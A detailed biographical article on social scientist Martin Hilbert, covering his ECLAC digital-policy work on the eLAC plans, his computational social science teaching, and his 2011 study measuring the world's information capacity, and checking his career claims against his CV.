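# Martin Hilbert: career and main works, from the UN in Chile to UC Davis

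## Education, appointments and teaching

Martin Hilbert (born 1977) is a social scientist and professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, who studies how digital technology affects societies. Before Davis, he worked in Santiago, Chile, at the UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), where he coordinated a programme on digital policy for the region's governments. Academics know him mostly for a 2011 paper in *Science*, written with Priscila López, which estimated how much information the world's technology could store, communicate and compute. Newspaper readers, especially in Latin America, are more likely to know him from interviews about big data and elections.

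The fullest record of Hilbert's career is his own *Curriculum Vitae* (Hilbert, 2024), which lists his degrees, advisers, posts and courses across twelve pages. The university's pages add little about his early years and mostly reprint the short biography at the top of that document.

### Two doctorates

Hilbert studied business administration at Friedrich-Alexander University Erlangen-Nuremberg, in Germany, and spent 2000–2001 on exchange at the University of Chile, in Santiago. In 2001 he took a research post at ECLAC, also in Santiago, which published two of his papers on the digital economy that year, before he had finished any of the degrees on his CV. He received a diploma in knowledge management from the University of Chile in 2002 and his German business degree (*Diplom-Kaufmann*, which he compares to an MBA) in 2003.

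Hilbert received his first doctorate, in economics and social science, from Erlangen-Nuremberg in 2006, while he was on ECLAC's staff in Chile. His adviser was Karl Albrecht Schachtschneider, a scholar of public law, which helps explain why a business graduate wrote about democratic institutions. The Berlin publisher Duncker & Humblot published the work in 2007 as a 303-page book, *Digitalisierung demokratischer Prozesse* ("Digitising democratic processes"). Its subtitle refers to the dangers and opportunities of information technology in *demokratische Willensbildung*, the process by which many private opinions become a public decision. This includes the debate before a vote as well as voting by computer. An English version, *Digital processes and democratic theory*, went online the same year. Hilbert returned to the theme in a 2009 journal article, whose subtitle refers to electronic voting,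 online consultations and the democratic value of "jumbled online chatter".

By then he had left Santiago for a second doctorate. He entered the Annenberg School of Communication at the University of Southern California (USC) in 2008 on a provost's fellowship, and finished in 2012 under Manuel Castells, the sociologist known for his work on the "network society". In *Martin Hilbert*, a participants' page from that time at the Santa Fe Institute (a complex systems research centre), he explained the move by saying that his UN years had convinced him the debate on digital development needed "a more solid theoretical and empirical grounding". He also described the two doctorates, one in economics and one in communication, as "same-same".

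The CV gives no title for the USC dissertation. The largest group of Hilbert's publications from 2010 to 2012 deals with how to add up the information in books, broadcasts, phone calls and hard disks in one unit. This group includes the *Science* paper, a two-part article on method and a 2011 conference paper on the world's capacity to communicate during digitisation. The dissertation was probably on the same subject, but he also wrote on others in those years. Several articles deal with the digital divide, the inequality between people or countries in access to digital technology or in its use, and a long 2012 article in *Psychological Bulletin* traces biases in human judgment to noise in the way people process information.

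### How long at the United Nations?

Nearly every short biography of Hilbert includes the claim that he served as an Economic Affairs Officer of the UN Secretariat for 15 years before he joined academia. It appears on the UC Davis communication department's staff page, in Coursera's *Martin Hilbert* and on Hilbert's own website. A differently worded biography, UC Davis' *Martin Hilbert*, also credits him with 15 years in that job. Because these pages share so much wording, they can't count as independent confirmation of each other.

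Hilbert's CV also opens with this claim, but the dates it lists don't add up to it. He was lead researcher on information technology for development at ECLAC from 2001 to 2005, then held a permanent appointment as Economic Affairs Officer from 2005 to 2014. Under the second post, he lists academic leave from August 2008 to December 2012, almost four and a half years, which covers his USC doctorate. The CV gives the years of each post but not the months, so each total is a range.

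| What one counts | Years |
|---|---|
| All time attached to ECLAC, 2001–2014 | 12 to 14 |
| The same, without the leave | about 7½ to 9½ |
| Time with the title of Economic Affairs Officer, 2005–2014 | 8 to 10 |
| The same, without the leave | about 3½ to 5½ |

No row in the table reaches 15 years. Counting calendar years from 2000 to 2014 inclusive would give 15, including the exchange year and the whole of the leave, but whether Hilbert counts this way is a guess. The job title is further off than the total, because the CV gives it only from 2005. The dates suggest that Hilbert was connected with ECLAC for about 13 years and worked there for eight or nine of them, roughly half of that working time as an Economic Affairs Officer.

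Hilbert was already rounding up his time at the commission when he was a student at USC. In the Santa Fe note from those years, he put it at ten years before USC, but by the dates on his CV it was less than eight.

"Before he joined academia" is also imprecise. While at USC, Hilbert called the move a "temporary sabbatical", but in his CV's list of research grants he writes that he "left the UN to join USC". These can both be true, since he kept his permanent appointment but gave up the daily work. He was teaching again soon after the leave ended, as an external professor at Adolfo Ibáñez University and the Pontifical Catholic University in Chile from 2013. His second stint at ECLAC can have lasted two years at most.

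### Davis and the Library of Congress

Hilbert became an assistant professor at Davis in 2014, an associate professor in 2017 and a full professor in 2019. Five years is quick for a progression that commonly takes a decade or more at American universities, though few assistant professors start with a paper in *Science* and a career in advising governments. He is in the Department of Communication and also belongs to the graduate group in computer science and the campus DataLab. He chairs the university's "designated emphasis" in computational social science, which graduate students can add to their own discipline.

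According to his CV, Hilbert was also a distinguished scholar at the Kluge Center, the research centre of the US Library of Congress, from 2016 to 2018. The Library's *Kluge Center Hosts Conversation on Big Data and Its Impact on Democracy* (2018) announced him as "distinguished visiting scholar" for a public event that April, and Turello uses the same title, in the past tense, in *Can Big Data Save Us from Ourselves?* on the Library's blog. Under awards, the CV lists the "offer" in 2016 of the Library's Papamarkou Chair in Education and Technology, to work on big data strategies for the Library. This doesn't show that he held the chair, and his list of posts doesn't include it.

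Hilbert resumed his ties to the Library in 2026, when he joined its Scholars Council for a term that runs to 2031. According to the Library of Congress' *The Scholars Council*, the Librarian of Congress selects members for five-year terms to advise on the institution's scholarly work, especially the Kluge Center and the Kluge Prize. The role does not affect his post at Davis. The Library's list of members did not include him in early March 2026, but his own biography mentioned the seat by August, so the appointment probably took effect between those dates.

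Nothing else about his position seems to have changed that year. UC Davis' *april media mentions* for 2026 lists him as professor of communication, the university catalogue listed him as chair of the designated emphasis in July, and his website still gave both roles in August. UC Davis' *Online Course*, an announcement of his teaching on AI, lists one newer affiliation alongside Communication, the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence and Experimental Futures.

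He also does paid work outside the university, some of it close to his research. His 2024 CV lists him as chief digital strategist of the Chilean mining company Collahuasi since 2020 and, since 2022, as an expert on algorithms for the Social Media Victims Law Center, a US law firm that sues social media companies on behalf of families. His work for the law firm is relevant to readers of his later papers on what such companies show to minors. He has also advised the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and UN bodies, including ECLAC again from 2018 to 2020.

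### Teaching computational social science

Hilbert first taught officials and economists, lecturing on digital development at ECLAC's summer school from 2001 to 2008. At USC he taught a graduate course on communication for international development. In 2013, the year after his second doctorate, his teaching shifted towards research methods. He taught network analysis at the Pontifical Catholic University in Santiago and began a graduate course on complex social systems, versions of which he gave at Adolfo Ibáñez, USC and UC Davis.

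That year he also launched a free massive open online course (MOOC) in Spanish, *CEPAL Charlas Sobre Sistemas Complejos Sociales* (ECLAC talks on complex social systems; CEPAL is the commission's Spanish acronym). The course was open to anyone and formed part of a UNESCO network of universities for the study of complex systems. In a complex social system, the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict from its individual members. Traffic jams and market panics are common examples.

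That interest leads fairly directly to computational social science, the study of society with large digital datasets, simulation, network analysis and machine learning. Hilbert now does most of his teaching in this field. UC Davis' *Computational Social Science, Designated Emphasis* presents it as a way for students who can already program to learn social theory and find unanswered questions in it, and for social scientists to learn to handle data and build models. The questions are often old ones about influence, conformity or how institutions change, but researchers can now study them using the records people leave online and the computing power to analyze those records.

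Hilbert's main course in the field, which he organised across the whole University of California system, began in 2018 with a $110,000 grant from the university's central office. In *UC Computational Social Science*, Hilbert calls it the first online course that professors from all ten campuses taught together. A former learner's review on Class Central, a course review site, also mentions teachers from all ten campuses, but does not confirm that the course was the first of its kind. The original version has ten lessons, each with about an hour and forty minutes of lectures. In 2020 the material went onto Coursera, a commercial online learning platform, as a programme of five linked courses.

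Four of the guests speak in the opening course. According to UC Davis' *UC Computational Social Science MOOC*, Joshua Blumenstock of Berkeley shows what digital traces can reveal in poor countries, Christian Shelton of Riverside introduces machine learning, James Fowler of San Diego covers social networks, and Paul Smaldino of Merced explains simulation. Later courses include exercises, such as running text through IBM's Watson software to estimate the writer's personality and training two of Google's small image or sound classifiers to see where they fail.

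The final project puts the methods to work on one case, in four steps.

1. Students "scrape" a social media site, which means running a program that reads its pages and saves the contents as a table.
2. They turn the table into a network, in which each person is a point and each contact between two people a line, and draw it to see who is central and where the clusters are.
3. They analyse the texts with natural language processing, software that sorts or scores writing, for example by emotion.
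4. They build an agent-based model, a simulated population in which every member follows a few simple rules, and check whether those rules could have produced the pattern they found.

Scraping, mapping and scoring describe what happened on the site, while the last step, simulation, proposes a reason for it. In the best-known model of this sort, by the economist Thomas Schelling, households move only when too few of their neighbours resemble them. The simulated city still splits into separate districts, although no household requires that much separation. A well-known weakness of the method is that different sets of rules can produce the same pattern, so a good match shows only that an explanation is possible. Showing that it's the right one takes further data, and UC Davis suitably describes the mechanisms as "possible". Students also use the model to try out changes that nobody has made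 in the real world, which Hilbert regards as a large part of the appeal.

The number of people who take these courses is uncertain. Hilbert reports about 35,000 sign-ups in the first year on Coursera, and his CV lists 50,000 learners by May 2024, but Coursera showed 18,168 people enrolled in the *Computational Social Science Specialization* on 10 November 2026. A running total can't fall, so the figures must measure different things. Most likely the older ones add up sign-ups for the five separate courses, while Coursera's counts only people who joined the whole programme.

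Far fewer students finish the programme than start it. Coursera's *Computational Social Science Capstone Project*, the required final project, has 5,210 enrolments, so at most about that many people have completed the programme. Hilbert's ten Coursera courses had 105,302 learners in total in the November count. UC Davis's statement that over 100,000 students have "taken" his courses is fair if taking a course means signing up for it.

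The university also overstates the programme's standing in its publicity. It advertises the programme as voted the best online course of all time, but a few lines later says only that it placed in the top 100 of a Class Central list. About three quarters of the people who rate it on Coursera give it five stars.

On campus, Hilbert teaches undergraduates an online version of the same material and a second course, Digital Technology and Social Change, which he has run since 2015 and also made into a Coursera programme in April 2024. He teaches graduate courses on information theory, the mathematics of how much a receiver learns from a message, which provides the unit of measurement for much of his research.

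His most recent course, from 2025, is about AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, alone or with other agents. In *AI Agents Online Course*, Hilbert says it is for professionals and students who want to use such systems at work. It takes about nine hours and is much more practical than the social science programme. According to the outline in Coursera's *AI Agents*, students begin with prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. They learn to specify a role, an audience and a style, and to have the model reason in steps before it answers. Next they chain prompts and software tools into a workflow, a fixed sequence of tasks, and consider where a person should check the result. The last module covers jobs and common fears about AI.

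In the fourth of the five modules, Hilbert returns to his older interests. The module covers systems of several agents, which he teaches as agent-based models, the same kind of model that students in the other programme build to imitate a society. He also uses the same vocabulary. Students look at feedback loops, in which one agent's output becomes another's input and errors can grow or die out, and at the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting ones that already work. The course had 6,094 enrolments in September 2025, according to Coursera's *AI Agents*, and 22,327 on 10 November 2026. That is already more than Coursera shows for the whole computational social science programme, which opened five years earlier.

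## Digital policy work at ECLAC

ECLAC is one of the UN's five regional commissions. Its staff study the economies of Latin America and the Caribbean, advise governments there and bring them together when they want a common position, but it has no power over them. In July 2000, around the time Hilbert reached Santiago, Brazil and ECLAC gathered the region's governments in Florianópolis to discuss information technology. According to a later ECLAC book, the governments declared that they hoped to become "full-fledged members of the information society by the year 2005". But in 2005 internet penetration in the region was only 15%, compared with 51% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

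The UN's World Summit on the Information Society met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005, and produced 67 principles and 167 broad targets for 2015. In *eLAC Action Plans*, a personal account, Hilbert recalls lunches with Latin American diplomats during the Geneva negotiations. It became clear there, he writes, that any compromise between Europe and Africa would be very general and that Latin America's own concerns were getting lost.

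In Hilbert's account, a regional plan could be more specific and might encourage governments to write national strategies. It could also run for two or three years at a time, which made sense when nobody knew what technology would look like in 2015. Hilbert was promoting the idea, so his account isn't neutral, but the short plans that followed are consistent with it.

### From the first reports to Rio

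Hilbert came to digital policy through Jorge Katz, the director of ECLAC's division for production and productivity. In *United Nations ECLAC Information Society Programme*, Hilbert writes that Katz guided him through his first publications and took the Internet seriously as a tool for development when many people doubted it. Sceptics kept telling them that people can't eat computers. Katz and Hilbert wrote a paper together in 2002, *Toward a Conceptual Framework and Public Policy agenda for the Information Society*, and two books in 2003. The longer book, *Building an Information Society*, names Katz as director, Hilbert as researcher and 14 other contributors. The shorter one, *Road Maps towards an information society in Latin America and the Caribbean*, has 130 pages.

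In January 2003, the region's ministers met in Bávaro, in the Dominican Republic, to agree on a position for the summit. Hilbert says that the first draft of the Bávaro Declaration "was born on my computer" and that many others then gave it "political polishing". This is plausible, since he was a researcher at ECLAC, which organised the meeting, but it rests on his word. According to ECLAC's *Background*, the declaration brought Internet governance (who controls the network's shared rules and addresses) and open-source software into the summit's official process for the first time.

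The plan took another two and a half years. João Carlos Ferraz, who succeeded Katz as director, promoted it with Hilbert. The European Commission paid for much of the work through @LIS, a programme of cooperation with Latin America on digital policy, which allowed Hilbert to have a team for a task he had been handling alone. In May 2005, he and Ferraz showed governments an outline at a meeting in Quito, in a slide presentation that everyone called a "non-official document". A month later, ministers in Rio de Janeiro adopted the plan as eLAC2007.

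### How the plan worked

eLAC2007 had 30 goals and 70 activities for the years 2005 to 2007. Some goals set a number to reach, and others named a concrete action, such as linking the national education websites. The plan had no projects of its own. It relied on networks that already existed, such as RedCLARA, which connects the region's universities, and tried to coordinate them.

Each government named a contact, usually in its foreign ministry. Working groups took on ten of the goals. One country coordinated each group, and each country could have up to three members in it, from government, business or civil society. Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador and Trinidad and Tobago oversaw progress, and ECLAC served as technical secretariat.

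Few households had an internet connection, so under Goal 2, on community access, governments set a target of one public internet centre for every 20,000 people. ECLAC's observatory then collected figures from 14 countries, which Hilbert, Jordan and Othmer (2007) present in *Del eLAC2007 hacia el eLAC2010*. The average was one centre per 2,345 potential users, far better than the target. Only Nicaragua (52,964 per centre) and Paraguay (104,208) missed it. Ten of the twelve countries that met the target did so on figures from 2005, the year governments adopted it, so most of the success can't be due to the plan.

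ECLAC nevertheless graded goal 2 as "strong progress". The ratio also does not measure how many computers a centre has or how far people live from it. Hilbert and colleagues concluded that numerical goals are less useful when the indicators are imprecise, and suggested using regional averages as a benchmark for the next plan.

Other targets were much harder to meet. Goal 3 was to connect a third of public schools to the internet, but in the four countries with figures, which date from 2001 to 2005, only 2% to 13% were online. ECLAC monitored 27 goals and found enough progress on 15, moderate progress on five and none on seven. Hilbert's later statement that the plan "was successfully implemented" is generous given these results.

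### The cube framework

Digital policy covers cables, software, hospitals, schools, laws and budgets, and negotiators tended to discuss them all at once. Hilbert responded with a three-dimensional diagram that people in the region called "el cubo". He explains it in the 2012 article *Towards a Conceptual Framework for ICT for Development*.

One side of the cube holds the "horizontal layers" that every user needs: equipment and networks, general-purpose software, and skills. Another holds "vertical sectors" such as health, education, business and government, which move their work onto those networks. The third holds the "diagonal" policy areas that cut across the other two: regulation and incentives, including finance. The idea draws on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as waves of new technology that break up old ways of working. In Hilbert's version, policy directs the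 change that technology makes possible.

A patient in a rural clinic might need to consult a specialist in the capital by video. Hilbert also uses e-health as an example, to link goals 4, 17 and 25 of eLAC2007. The table does the same for the rest of the cube and includes ECLAC's grades from 2007.

| Part of the cube | What the consultation needs | Nearest goal | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer: infrastructure | A connection in the clinic | 4, online health centres | None |
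| Layer: generic services | Video and record-keeping software | 8, software | Moderate |
| Layer: skills | Staff who can use it | 9, training | Yes |
| Sector: health | Hospitals that offer remote appointments | 17, e-health | None |
| Policy: regulation | Rules on records and liability | 25, legislation | None |
| Policy: incentives | Money to pay for it | 23, financing | None |

A trained nurse can do little here without a connection, and a connection is of little use unless a hospital offers appointments. The cube makes these dependencies easy to see, but eLAC2007 presented its goals as a list and spread these six over four chapters. Neither of the two health goals had a working group.

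ECLAC partly blamed the framework in its own evaluation. It found the cube very useful for research, but warned that policymakers who plan with it may come to treat access as an end in itself. The next plan, eLAC2010, therefore had chapters on education, health, public administration and business, as well as infrastructure and policy tools. Hilbert accepts the criticism and calls the cube "rather hindering" when applied linearly to policy.

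He still uses the cube in his course on digital technology and social change. ECLAC also used it to design a questionnaire on digital government, which 106 municipalities in Chile and 77 in Peru answered. ECLAC's slides credit the diagram to Hilbert alone and date it to 2002. However, he wrote that year's paper on the framework with Katz, and the 2012 article presents it as a proposal by the commission. Most likely, Hilbert created the diagram himself and developed the ideas around it with others.

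### OSILAC and the indicators

This monitoring required comparable statistics, and in the early years ECLAC had few. Hilbert admits that he and his colleagues had worked with "quite unverified datapoints". They set up OSILAC, the observatory that later graded eLAC, with Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public funder of research in poorer countries.

Census answers can't be compared directly across countries if one census asks whether a home has a computer and another asks whether anyone there used one last month. OSILAC brought staff from 17 national statistics offices together in workshops and trained about 120 statisticians. It also converted more than 100 household surveys to common definitions and put them in one database.

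The same problem exists worldwide, and a partnership of eight UN agencies, the World Bank, the OECD and the European Commission drew up a list of core indicators to address it. The UN Statistical Commission, which sets international standards for official statistics, adopted the list. In his CV, Hilbert credits OSILAC with a "leadership role" in defining these indicators, but in his personal account he says only that it helped design some of those for household surveys. The weaker claim is safer because so many organisations were involved.

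OSILAC was both participant and judge, which is awkward. It led the work on Goal 26 of eLAC2007, which was about indicators and measurement, and graded that goal "strong progress" in its own monitoring. No outsider gave that grade, though it may well have been deserved.

The observatory continued after Hilbert left ECLAC. ECLAC's *Implementation of WSIS Action Lines in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2016) describes it as still supporting measurement in the region and updating the database of household surveys.

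### The Delphi survey and its critics

To prepare eLAC2010, ECLAC asked people outside government what should be in it. It used a Delphi survey, in which participants answer in several rounds and see the earlier results before they answer again. A policy Delphi is meant to find where interests differ as well as where people agree. The survey ran for five rounds from April 2006 to September 2007, with European money and advice on method from Ian Miles of Manchester Business School, according to Hilbert and Othmer in *eLAC Policy Priorities Delphi*.

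1. Online, 155 contributions. Participants reviewed the 30 themes of eLAC2007. Seven lost importance, including free software and Internet governance, and seven new ones came in, including telemedicine and electronic commerce.
2. Online, 501 contributions. Participants ranked the themes. Connections for schools and local governments came out near the top, as did training for small firms and workers. ECLAC found the agreement between very different countries surprising.
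3. In person, 116 contributions. Participants turned the priorities into draft goals, some with the target percentages still blank.
4. Online, 618 contributions. Participants chose 70 top goals, which ECLAC merged into 65.
5. In person, 64 contributions. Participants checked the result.

The rounds received 1,454 contributions in total, according to Hilbert, Miles and Othmer's *Foresight tools for participative policy-making in inter-governmental processes in developing countries* (2009). The number of people is smaller, because anyone could take part in several rounds. If nobody answered twice within a round, between 618 and 1,454 people took part.

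The survey clearly influenced the plan. Its last online round grouped the goals under six headings, and the six chapters of eLAC2010 cover the same subjects. But governments made the final decisions, and the plan they approved in San Salvador in February 2008 had 83 goals, 18 more than the survey had produced. Hilbert, Miles and Othmer report that governments came to value this kind of advice, though all three had worked on the survey.

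They believe it was the most extensive online exercise of its kind in the history of intergovernmental processes in the developing world. The earlier working document made that claim only for Latin America and the Caribbean.

The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups that work on Internet policy, was less impressed with how open the process was. "Participation has always been the Achilles' heel of eLAC2007," its regional policy coordinator, Valeria Betancourt, said in a report by APC (2007). The Bávaro Declaration had promised "close coordination with private enterprise and civil society", but APC complained of too little information and no channels for consultation. In 2006 it proposed remedies, which went to the plan's coordination meeting that November. APC lists a newsletter and the foresight study, which included a public survey,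 among the measures ECLAC then took. However, the Delphi survey had begun in April, so the proposal may have shaped it but probably didn't prompt it.

The Delphi addressed only part of the complaint. Civil society made 12% of the online contributions and business made 39%. People with a master's degree or doctorate made 62%. The Delphi also dealt with what the next plan should contain, while APC wanted a say in carrying plans out. In March 2008, after eLAC2010 had been approved, APC (2008) repeated the criticism and asked for a civil society delegate in the group that coordinated the plan.

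By then APC had also helped get free software, creative industries and alternative technologies into eLAC2010, although all three were among the themes that had lost importance in the survey's first round. It seems that traditional lobbying could still get themes included despite the survey results.

### Nine plans, no outside verdict

Governments have renewed the plan ever since, and ECLAC is still its secretariat. ECLAC's *Digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean* gives the history up to eLAC2026.

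| Plan | Where and when governments adopted it |
|---|---|
| eLAC2007 | Rio de Janeiro, 2005 |
| eLAC2010 | San Salvador, 2008 |
| eLAC2015 | Lima, 2010 |
| eLAC2018 | Mexico City, 2015 |
| eLAC2020 | Cartagena, 2018 |
| eLAC2022 | Online, with Ecuador presiding, 2020 |
| eLAC2024 | Montevideo, 2022 |
| eLAC2026 | Santiago, 2024 |
| eLAC2028 | São Paulo, 2026 |

A 2013 conference in Montevideo also agreed on a work plan for the last years of eLAC2015. eLAC2010 had an unusually large number of goals, with 83 compared with 23 in eLAC2018 and 38 in eLAC2026. Civil society groups now have formal observer status on the plan's board, although APC had asked for a delegate. In 2025 the board added a working group for the Caribbean, where fixed broadband is slower than in Latin America, as Herakleous shows in *The eLAC Action Plan for the Caribbean*.

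The newest plan is largely about AI. Governments adopted it on 2 December 2026, with 36 objectives, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026). Marco Llinás, who heads ECLAC's division for productive development, told reporters that the region needn't compete in every part of the AI industry. He wants countries to buy from several suppliers and to keep some control over data held in foreign companies' data centres on their territory. Twenty-four countries approved the plan, and Brazil took over the presidency, as Rodríguez (2026) reports in *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital...*

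It is hard to say whether the plans have had much effect, because no independent evaluation of their results seems to exist. ECLAC, eLAC's secretariat, wrote the monitoring reports on eLAC2007, eLAC2015 and eLAC2026. In 2015 eLAC won a prize from the World Summit process for its contribution to the summit's goals, but the prize didn't measure eLAC's effects.

An evaluator would also struggle to separate the plan's effect from other influences. Phone companies and national programmes were spreading Internet access anyway, and a 2007 database listed 1,543 digital projects in the region. ECLAC found that the action goals of eLAC2007 advanced more when a clear mechanism or a partner organisation supported them. This finding is useful to planners, but some of those partners might have done the same work without eLAC. The better argument for the plan is that it gave officials a regular reason to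 meet and compare figures, which governments have valued enough to renew the plan eight times.

### Credit and money

Hilbert's CV says he is recognised for designing the region's first digital action plan "with the governments" of its countries, so he claims shared credit. He seems to have drafted early texts, supplied the structure of eLAC2007 and done much of the persuading, including visits to more than a dozen countries in a few weeks before eLAC2010. His website quotes an unnamed person who remembers eLAC as something "curiously promoted by a German linked to UN-ECLAC". ECLAC's official histories name no staff, which is normal for UN documents, so the absence of his name neither supports nor weakens his claim.

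Governments negotiated the plans, approved them and had to carry them out. Seven of the nine plans date from after Hilbert went on leave in 2008. Brazil helped to convene the meetings in Florianópolis and Rio, and Ecuador led the first steering group. Inside ECLAC, Katz gave Hilbert his start, and Ferraz was his director while Hilbert coordinated the programme's 12 staff and some 200 consultants. Julia Othmer wrote up the Delphi study with Hilbert. The economist Wilson Peres and Hilbert edited *Information Societies in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a 350-page book with 19 co-authors, published in Spanish in 2009 and in English in 2010.

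Biographical notes credit Hilbert with raising over US$24 million. Five ECLAC projects on his CV add up to about that sum.

| Project | Joint resources (US$) | Hilbert's role |
|---|---|---|
| @LIS2 | 17,000,000 | Main negotiator |
| @LIS | 5,500,000 | Principal investigator |
| OSILAC | 1,500,000 | Principal investigator |
| Review of digital development in the region | 140,000 | Principal investigator |
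| Research with the Telefónica Foundation | 83,000 | Principal investigator |

The totals are "joint resources", which include ECLAC's own contribution as well as money from donors, so "raising" overstates the amount he brought in. The projects he led come to about $7.2 million. The rest was for @LIS2, the second round of European funding, which he negotiated in 2008. He then declined to lead it and left for USC, and his colleagues ran it from 2009 to 2012, while he was on leave.

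## Measuring the world's information

At ECLAC, Hilbert spent years trying to get one more question about computers into national household surveys. Progress was slow, and the indicators every government could accept were often obsolete. So he decided to build a database himself, as he told Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, in the interview *Martin Hilbert on the world's information capacity* (2014). Official statistics counted phones, computers and subscriptions, but he also wanted to know how much information went through them.

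Hilbert worked with Priscila López, a graduate student at the Open University of Catalonia, whom he credits with leading the work on the database. Colleagues in the field were discouraging, and one reaction was "utopian megalomania". In the finished paper, Hilbert and López thank "colleagues who motivated us by doubting the feasibility of this undertaking".

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* came out in *Science* in February 2011, while Hilbert was a doctoral student at USC. In it, Hilbert and López asked how much information humankind could handle with its technology, and how that amount changed between 1986 and 2007. They covered 60 technologies, including vinyl records, X-ray film, postal letters, satellite television and supercomputers. They used more than 1,100 sources, listed in an appendix of about 300 pages.

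The detailed work on storage and communication focused on four years: 1986, when the digital age had barely begun; 1993, the start of the Internet and mobile phone era; 2000, the height of the dot-com bubble; and 2007, the last year with reliable worldwide statistics.

### The estimates

An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.

| | 1986 | 2007 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage (exabytes) | 2.6 | 295 | 23% | 40 months |
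| Broadcasting (exabytes a year) | 432 | 1,900 | 6% | 12.3 years |
| Two-way communication (exabytes a year) | 0.28 | 65 | 28% | 34 months |
| General-purpose computing (trillion instructions a second) | 300 | 6,400,000 | 58% | 18 months |

These growth rates must be per person, although this isn't stated in the abstract. Hilbert gave Muehlhauser the doubling times as per-person figures, and they match the rates. For example, a quantity that doubles every 40 months grows by 23% a year. The totals grew slightly faster. In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (2012), a two-part article on method, Hilbert and López put total growth at 25% a year for storage, 7% for broadcasting and 61% for general-purpose computing. The world economy grew by about 6% a year over the same period.

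Television made up at least 93% of all information communicated, because video takes far more bits than speech or text. Storage capacity grew faster than communication. In 1986 the world's paper, tape and vinyl could have held less than 1% of what people received in a year, but by 2007 storage devices could have held 16%.

General-purpose computers are machines that people direct themselves, such as laptops, servers, phones and game consoles. Their share of the computing capacity that Hilbert and López counted fell from 41% in 1986 to 3% in 2007. The rest was in specialised chips inside other devices, and graphics processors had provided the largest share of that capacity since the mid-1990s. Hilbert and López counted only three kinds of specialised chip, so the true share of general-purpose computers was probably even smaller.

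Most stored information became digital only between 2000 and 2007. The digital share was less than 1% in 1986, 25% in 2000 and 94% in 2007. Vinyl records held 14% of the total in 1986 and audiocassettes 12%, according to eWeek's *Global Data Storage Capacity Totals 295 Exabytes*. Paper's share fell from 0.33% to 0.007%, although the amount of information on paper more than doubled. Two-way communication was 99.9% digital by 2007, but broadcasting was only 25% digital. Because broadcasting carried far more information, most of what reached people in 2007 was still analogue.

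### From devices to bits

Hilbert and López first sorted technologies by their main function into storage, which keeps information over time, communication, which moves it from place to place, and computing, which transforms it. DVDs can also be sent by post, but nobody has statistics on how many are, so they counted DVDs only as storage. For storage and communication, the calculation then has three steps.

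1. Count the devices of each kind in the world.
2. Multiply by the capacity of each device in binary digits, the 0s and 1s it can hold or carry. For an analogue device, such as an old television, work out how many 0s and 1s would reproduce the picture on the screen.
3. Convert the result into optimally compressed bits, a unit that counts information after redundancy is removed. This requires an estimate of how much of the content is text, image, sound or video, and of how well the usual software of that year compressed each.

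The third step comes from Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in 1948. For Shannon, one bit is the amount of information that halves the receiver's uncertainty. If two frames of a film are identical, the second gives the viewer no new information, however many 0s and 1s it takes up. Compression software removes such repetition, so the smallest size a file can be compressed to is a fair estimate of the information in it.

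In the second part of the 2012 article, Hilbert and López use the example of one megabyte of disk space filled with video. They take MPEG-4, the standard in 2007, as the best compression available, which shrinks video to a sixtieth of its original size.

| Year | Usual video compression | Calculation | Information in 1 MB of disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | None | 1/60 | 0.0167 MB |
| 1993 | Cinepak, 20 to 1 | 20/60 | 0.33 MB |
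| 2000 | MPEG-1, 27 to 1 | 27/60 | 0.45 MB |
| 2007 | MPEG-4, 60 to 1 | 60/60 | 1 MB |

If the world had 1,000 such disks in 1986 and 2,000 in 2007, the hardware capacity would have doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 megabytes, but the information on the disks would have grown 120-fold, from 16.7 to 2,000 megabytes. This adjustment is similar to the one economists make to prices for inflation. The effect was smaller across all kinds of content than for video, but a given Internet connection carried about three times as much information in 2007 as it would have in 1986.

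The unit has some odd consequences. Compression applies to each file separately, so two copies of the same film count twice. "Optimal" means the best software of 2007, so anyone with better software could recalculate the totals. The compression can also discard detail that people can't see or hear, which makes the definition looser than Shannon's. A spoken word contains about 750 times as much information as a written one, because a listener also learns who is speaking and in what tone. The unit measures only the quantity of information, not its meaning or value.

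### Why computing needs a different unit

A computer's output depends on its hardware and on its algorithms, the procedures it follows. Halving the number of steps an algorithm needs speeds up a computation as much as doubling the processor's speed. Hilbert and López adjusted for compression, but they could not adjust for algorithms because nobody collects statistics on which ones the world's computers run, or how often.

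They therefore measured computing in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), which covers hardware alone. They chose MIPS mainly because data for the 1980s and 1990s were plentiful, and they acknowledge that it favours some computer designs.

One of the paper's best-known findings is that computing capacity grew two to three times as fast as storage and communication capacity. The real gap was probably wider, because the figures for storage and communication include progress in software, while those for computing leave it out.

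### Capacity and actual use

The largest uncertainty is the definition of "capacity", which can change a figure by a factor of 200. If every Internet subscription in 2007 had run at its advertised speed 24 hours a day, the traffic would have been 13,600 exabytes. People reported being online for an average of 1.6 hours a day, which reduces the figure to 907 exabytes. Connections were idle for most of that time, while their owners read. Traffic on the Internet's main lines was about 68 exabytes, or 0.5% of the installed capacity.

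The 2011 paper measures communication by actual use. Its broadcasting figure of 1,900 exabytes assumes that the average receiver was on for about three hours a day. With round-the-clock use, the figure would have been 15,900 exabytes. Hilbert and López had no data on how full the world's disks were, so they counted them all as full. Their storage figure of 295 exabytes is therefore a maximum, and comparing it with the communication figures means comparing capacity with actual use.

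Computing capacity is also an upper limit on use. Hilbert and López estimate that people used only 6% to 9% of their general-purpose computing power, and even this estimate counts a computer as in use whenever someone is sitting at it.

There are gaps in coverage too. Nobody had worldwide figures for traffic inside company networks or from surveillance cameras, so the inventory omits both.

### Was it the first study?

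In its press release, *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011), USC quoted Hilbert as calling the paper "the first study to quantify humankind's ability" to handle information. Another version of the release, Wu's *How much information is there in the world?* (2011), quotes him as saying "first time-series study".

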